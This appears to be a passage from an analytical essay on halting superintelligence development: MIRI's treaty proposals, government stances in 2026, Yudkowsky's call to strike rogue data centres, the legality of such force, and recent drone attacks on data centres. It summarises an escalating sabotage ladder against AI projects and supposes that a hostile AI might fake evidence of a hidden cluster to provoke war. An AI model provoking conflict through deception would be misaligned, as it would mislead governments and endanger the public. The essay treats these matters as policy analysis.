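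Smaller groups can move faster, which supports MIRI's choice to start with two countries. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain settled the text of the 1963 ban on most nuclear tests in less than two weeks, although they had been discussing a ban for years and had recently come close to war over Cuba. The START treaty on nuclear arsenals took the two superpowers nine years of intermittent talks. Both examples suggest that "immediate" is realistic only for the last step, after much of the preparation is done. In the United States, a formal treaty would also need the consent of two-thirds of the Senate.

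MIRI proposes working up to the agreement in stages. The United States and China would first start tracking their own chips and promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure. They would then set up secure channels between senior officials and tell each other about major training runs in advance. Negotiations on binding limits would come later.

### Where governments stood in 2026

Some campaigners want a ban now. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, called for one in June in the online magazine Persuasion. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, Miotti (2026) wrote that the United States should ban superintelligence at home and then build an international agreement. Miotti admitted that there was "minimal appetite in Washington for international cooperation", but observed that people had said the same about nuclear non-proliferation and that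 nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty is an encouraging precedent for cooperation, but a weaker one for a halt. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all acquired nuclear weapons outside the treaty, and the world survived because nobody used them. A halt on superintelligence would fail if even one country stayed out and built it.

Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* replied to Miotti that nobody can ban something that doesn't exist. But governments banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, before any army had used them in battle, and a compute cap would apply to training runs, which already exist. The reply is more persuasive as a warning about politics, because a government that regards superintelligence as science fiction will not give up much to prevent it. Miotti repeated the call in TIME on 23 September, in *Governments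 Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urging governments not to wait for "another warning shot".

World leaders were meeting at the UN that week, and 128 of the 194 speeches in the General Assembly mentioned AI, up from five speeches four years earlier. Finland and Norway led a joint statement, which the President of the Republic of Finland published as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The president of the European Commission and the leaders or foreign ministers of 20 countries signed it at first. They asked for mandatory testing before companies release AI models and for shared reporting of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards and enable verification, but they did not ask anyone to stop training. By 25 September, Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim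 Çağrısı* (2026) counted 26 countries behind the call, still without the United States or China.

The American government opposes the whole approach. In June a State Department official rejected a global framework for AI and urged countries to see AI as an opportunity, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). At the Security Council in September, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". China called for shared governance at the same meeting, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). China risks little by supporting UN oversight while the United States refuses it, so its call is weak evidence that it would accept limits on its own training.

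After a summit in Washington that month, the two countries reached a narrower agreement. They announced a channel for handling AI-related incidents and scheduled a dialogue on AI for November, as Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*. The channel resembles an early step in MIRI's staged plan, but neither government promised to disclose or limit its training runs.

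Yudkowsky had never expected governments to adopt his proposal. In the addendum of 31 March 2023 to the TIME essay, he wrote that he had spent twenty years trying to create better options and now expected everyone to die. He still thought that if enough people decided they wanted to live, a coalition of nuclear powers could choose to act, for example the United States, Britain and China without Russia.

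## The threat of force against countries outside the agreement

A treaty normally binds only the states that join it, so a government that refused to sign a halt could host the training that everyone else had banned. Yudkowsky wrote in the TIME essay that if intelligence showed a country outside the agreement was building a GPU cluster, other governments should fear a war less than a breach of the moratorium, and should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike."

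Yudkowsky also asked governments to rank preventing human extinction by AI above preventing a full nuclear exchange. He wanted them to say openly that allied nuclear countries would "run some risk of nuclear exchange" to make large training runs less likely.

Yudkowsky would have governments act while a cluster is still under construction. A large cluster could finish a banned training run in days, so governments that waited for proof of training would often act too late. To strike earlier, though, they would have to judge what an unfinished building was for.

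### Reactions to the essay

In *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI*, VICE wrote that Yudkowsky wanted to "threaten to nuke countries" that kept researching AI. His essay contains no such threat, but VICE's other argument doesn't depend on that misreading. The Pentagon had recently shot down a Chinese balloon over the United States, and VICE found it hard to imagine the US responding to the bombing of a data centre in San Antonio with anything less than full military force. It thought China would be no more forgiving.

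On 30 March 2023, the day after TIME published the essay, Peter Doocy of Fox News raised it at a White House briefing (Asher, *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks*, 2023). According to the White House transcript, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023), Doocy quoted the essay's prediction that "literally everyone on Earth will die" and asked whether it was crazy. Jean-Pierre laughed, called the question dramatic and said the administration had a comprehensive process for AI risks. Doocy hadn't mentioned airstrikes, so the exchange doesn't show what the administration thought of them.

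People who already worried about AI risk disagreed about the threat of force. Yudkowsky's defenders said he was only being frank about how governments would treat anything they believed more dangerous than nuclear weapons. They expected small countries to back down before anyone used force. Opponents replied that most treaties rely on sanctions, or on the threat that other members will stop complying too, and that bombing a country that never signed goes well beyond enforcing a treaty. Some also feared the essay would alienate people who were sympathetic to AI safety but still wanted to use AI to improve the world.

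### Whether the threat would make anyone safer

Critics asked what would happen if China told the United States to dismantle OpenAI and ban AI research within six months, or China would bomb its data centres. They thought the United States would almost certainly refuse, because giving in would invite more ultimatums, and would probably speed up its research and hide its data centres. China would then have to back down or start a war that might turn nuclear, and the danger from AI would not have fallen.

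Yudkowsky had a different case in mind, in which several great powers, including China and the United States, act together against one that refuses. Such a coalition could apply far more pressure than a single rival, and could more credibly claim that it was not seeking an advantage. But a nuclear-armed state that refused would have the same reasons not to give in.

Whether a strike is worth the risk depends on how likely the data centre is to cause extinction. Let *q* be that probability, and *r* the share of the danger that a strike would remove. Let *n* be the probability that the strike leads to nuclear war, and *w* the loss from nuclear war as a fraction of the loss from extinction. The strike reduces the expected loss only when

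*n* × *w* < *q* × *r*.

If a nuclear war would kill half of humanity (*w* = 0.5), the highest risk of nuclear war worth accepting is as follows.

| Chance that the data centre causes extinction | If the strike removes half the danger | If the strike removes a tenth of it |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 18% |
| 10% | 10% | 2% |
| 1% | 1% | 0.2% |

Someone as pessimistic as Yudkowsky could accept a strike with a high risk of nuclear war, while someone who puts the chance of extinction from AI at 1% should accept almost no such risk. People who also count the future generations that extinction would prevent could accept more risk, because they see nuclear war as a smaller loss relative to extinction.

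The probability in the formula is for one data centre, and it may be much lower than the probability that AI eventually kills everyone. By 2025, developers had trained dozens of models above the draft treaties' limit without causing human extinction. Even to a pessimist, the danger from one more such run would hardly justify risking nuclear war. A better argument for striking is that if one country escapes the halt, others will follow and the race will resume. That argument is reasonable, but it depends on a forecast of how governments would behave, which is harder to defend than a claim about what is happening inside a data centre.

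Critics also thought that a world worried enough to risk nuclear war would have better options, such as cutting off a refusing country's chips and internet access or spending trillions of dollars on alignment research. They thought it would be plainly wrong, for example, to bomb Uganda for building an AI to find a cure for a disease when it had never signed the treaty. They added that a hostile AI might fake evidence of a hidden cluster to provoke a war.

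### Yudkowsky's replies

In an addendum of 30 March, Yudkowsky answered the charge that he had advocated violence. He argued that every law rests on force, since people who defy the law go to jail, and that an effective treaty may mean sanctions that starve families or a war that kills people. He thought writers should state such consequences openly, and he invited critics to argue that his treaty did not justify them. He also distinguished lawful force from violence, arguing that someone who shoots a city councillor over planning rules cannot excuse the shooting by saying that the police would have enforced the rules by force.

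The distinction is sound within a country, where everyone is subject to the same law. It is less helpful against a state that has rejected the treaty, because the dispute is about whether anyone may lawfully use force against that state.

In a second addendum, on 31 March, Yudkowsky rejected the claim that he had proposed nuclear strikes, and he supported the taboo against using nuclear weapons first. He meant that governments should accept the risk of nuclear retaliation, and that the coalition should destroy the data centre with conventional weapons even if its owner had nuclear weapons and threatened to use them in response.

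He also argued that governments should announce all this beforehand. Suppose that Britain, the United States and China believe large training runs could kill everyone, and Russia builds a cluster and promises a nuclear response to any attack. If Russia wrongly expects the others to back down, both sides could end up in a war that neither wanted. Yudkowsky said the three countries should state their intentions clearly even if their fears about AI were mistaken, because Russia needs to know what they will do. He blamed a lack of such clarity for both world wars.

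The Second World War is a poor example, because Britain publicly guaranteed Poland's independence in March 1939 and Germany invaded five months later anyway. A clear threat prevents a war only if the other side believes it and would rather give way than fight. If Russia were just as explicit about retaliating, each government would know what the other had promised and still have to decide whether to test it.

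Yudkowsky conceded that it would be extraordinary for an alliance to declare its intent to strike countries outside it. But he preferred this to relying on every country to sign voluntarily, which he thought impossible.

### Earlier strikes on weapons programmes

Yudkowsky cited Israel's 1981 bombing of Osirak, an unfinished Iraqi reactor, as a precedent. He argued that without the raid, Iraq might well have had nuclear weapons when it invaded Kuwait nine years later. Historians dispute how much the raid achieved. Afterwards Iraq pursued a secret programme to enrich uranium, and inspectors uncovered its full extent only after the 1991 Gulf War.

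In 2007 Israel destroyed a suspected reactor in Syria, and no war followed. Israel did not officially admit the raid until 2018, and Syria denied that it had been building a reactor. Israel's silence probably made it easier for Syria not to retaliate.

Iraq and Syria had no nuclear weapons, so neither raid shows how a nuclear power would respond. The precedents that MIRI offers also involve countries without nuclear weapons. They include the 1998 bombing of Iraq after it obstructed weapons inspectors, the Stuxnet cyberattack that destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges in 2010, and the Israeli and American airstrikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. Those airstrikes did not end the dispute, since the United States was at war with Iran by March 2026.

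*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) gives a closer case, listing American cyber sabotage of North Korea's nuclear programme among past attempts to stop a rival's weapons. North Korea has had nuclear weapons since 2006, so the case suggests that a nuclear power may put up with covert sabotage, though North Korea also kept building weapons.

### What Article XII would allow

Article XII of the draft treaty on the If Anyone Builds It website puts the essay's demand into legal terms. A party may take Protective Actions when there is "credible evidence" that a state or anyone else is trying to build superintelligence, or is about to. This applies whether a state is a party, never joined or has withdrawn. The draft treats unauthorised training above its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so credible evidence of such training would be enough.

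Except in emergencies, a party must first try measures short of force, such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council. Any cyberattack, seizure or military strike that follows must be necessary and proportionate, and the party must limit harm to civilians "wherever practical". It may not use the treaty as a pretext to annex territory or overthrow a government.

The attacker must also publicly name its targets and state what would make it stop, either at the start or as soon as security permits. The announcement would reassure other countries that the attack was limited, but it would take away the attacked country's option of staying silent, which Syria had in 2007. A government may feel it has to respond when a rival publicly announces an attack on its territory.

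Article XII does not require anyone's permission for an attack. The executive council reviews the attack afterward, and if it finds the attack unjustified, it can call for sanctions or make the attacker give up AI hardware. A majority of the council could reach that finding in the book's draft, but in MIRI's later version, either the United States or China could block a finding against itself.

Parties also promise not to treat a justified Protective Action as a provocation or retaliate against it. This promise would stop other members from joining a war on the target's side, but it would not restrain a target outside the treaty, which is the country most likely to retaliate.

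MIRI says similar agreements often leave such threats implicit. Its team stated this one openly because they think deterrence is essential to the agreement, and because a written rule can limit when countries use force. These limits improve on the essay, which had none. But each party judges for itself what counts as credible evidence and what counts as an emergency, so the limits would restrain a careful government more than one looking for an excuse to use force.

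### Whether self-defence covers a training run

The drafters base Article XII on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which preserves a state's right to defend itself "if an armed attack occurs". They argue that superintelligence would threaten every country and might arrive so fast that countries could defend themselves only by acting first. But a training run is not an armed attack, and its developers may not intend to hurt anyone.

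Some lawyers read Article 51 literally and reject any right to strike first. Others accept that right when an attack is imminent. They often cite the *Caroline*, an American steamer that British forces destroyed in 1837 because it was supplying rebels in Canada. The US Secretary of State, Daniel Webster, replied that the need for self-defence had to be "instant" and "overwhelming". In 2004 a panel of senior figures advising the UN Secretary-General accepted force against an imminent attack if nothing else would stop it and the response was proportionate. For more distant threats, it wanted governments to go to the Security Council.

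An attack on a half-built data centre would be hard to justify under that test. A party that had spent months on sanctions could show that it had tried other means, but the delay would suggest that the threat was not imminent. The drafters' best reply is that no one can calculate when training becomes dangerous, so a government that waits for certainty loses its last chance to act. The United States made a similar argument in 2002, when it proposed adapting the idea of imminence to weapons that can be used without warning. The next year it invaded Iraq, partly over weapons that turned out not to exist, and governments have been wary of the argument since.

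The Osirak raid is also a bad legal precedent, because the UN Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned it as a clear violation of the UN Charter. An AI treaty could not remove this problem, because states that have not signed it keep their rights under the Charter, which overrides other treaties.

The Security Council could make the use of force lawful by authorising it. But each of its five permanent members can veto a decision, so it could do this only against a country that none of them wanted to protect. Yudkowsky's defence of force depends on its being lawful, and the coalition would have no clear way to make it lawful against Russia, his own example, because Russia has a veto.

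### Sabotage without a treaty

Some strategists think that threats alone could restrain AI development. In March 2025 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed what they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. The name copies mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither side could launch a nuclear attack and survive the retaliation. Their paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*, argues that any state that tried to dominate the others with AI should expect its rivals to disable the project, because they would lose whether the AI escaped control or obeyed its makers.

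They describe a series of escalating steps. A state would begin by spying, then use insiders or hackers to secretly sabotage a training run. If that failed, it could openly launch cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply. Physical attacks on data centres come later, though they consider these "likely unnecessary". They also recommend building data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

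Burying a data centre would offer limited protection. Hendrycks and his co-authors estimate that an underground one would take three to five times as long to build and cost several hundred billion dollars in total, and insiders or hackers could still sabotage the project.

Hendrycks and colleagues think this standoff is already the default and needs no lengthy negotiations. That would suit Yudkowsky's purpose, because a state could not escape the threat by refusing to sign an agreement. They agree with him that governments would break a treaty with no threat of force behind it. However, they want to stop only projects that threaten other states, and they don't expect the standoff to last for decades. Sabotage would also be a weak basis for a thirty-year halt, because an attack that looks like an ordinary software fault delays the project without deterring anyone, and the target may retaliate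 if everyone can see who attacked it.

The threat also has to be believable. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* argues that stability requires each side to see what the other is building and to be able to sabotage it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, object that the standoff works only if leaders already believe in it, and that someone may always fail to recognize it. They conclude that threats of sabotage and an unrestrained race both raise the risk of nuclear escalation, and they cannot tell which raises it more.

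There is also precedent for backing away. Hendrycks and his co-authors recall that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It never did, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), which considers strikes on data centres, points out that the two leading AI powers today both have nuclear weapons.

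### The attacks on data centres in 2026

When Yudkowsky wrote the essay, bombing a data centre sounded far-fetched to many readers. In March 2026, early in the war between the United States and Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. Amazon said in September that it could not restore data stored only at two of the sites. Most customers recovered using copies stored elsewhere, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*.

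That autumn Russia struck data centres in Ukraine, and Ukraine retaliated. Between 8 and 11 October Ukrainian drones hit three data centres belonging to Yandex, Russia's largest internet company, including one that housed two of its three supercomputers. They then hit an AI centre that Sberbank was building and a data centre serving the social network VKontakte. Yandex had practised for losing only one data centre. Most experts expected repairs to take months or years, according to Fortune's *This effectively sets Russia far behind in the AI race* (2026).

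The attacks leave little doubt that a determined military could carry out the strikes Yudkowsky described. Data centres are large and cannot move, and a drone carrying a fairly small explosive can cause lasting damage. Russia will also struggle to replace Yandex's American chips, which supports the idea that a coalition controlling the chip supply could prolong the effect of a strike. The threat of attack alone may affect where companies build. The Emirates are reportedly reviewing plans for Stargate UAE, a huge AI campus that Iran has threatened.

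A strike can destroy a data centre, but the owner of a finished model can copy it to another country in advance. Ukraine limited the damage from Russian attacks by keeping important data on servers in allied European states. A coalition that struck after training had finished might therefore destroy the data centre but leave a copy of the model intact.

The strikes on Yandex also disrupted payments, navigation and taxi services across Russia, because some of the sites ran ordinary internet services as well as AI. Attacks under Article XII could cause similar disruption wherever a government trained AI at sites that also ran services the public depended on.

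Russia has nuclear weapons and did not use them in response. That is mildly reassuring, but Russia had already been at war with Ukraine for more than four years and was bombing its cities and power stations. A government at peace would have to decide whether an attack on its data centre was the start of a war.
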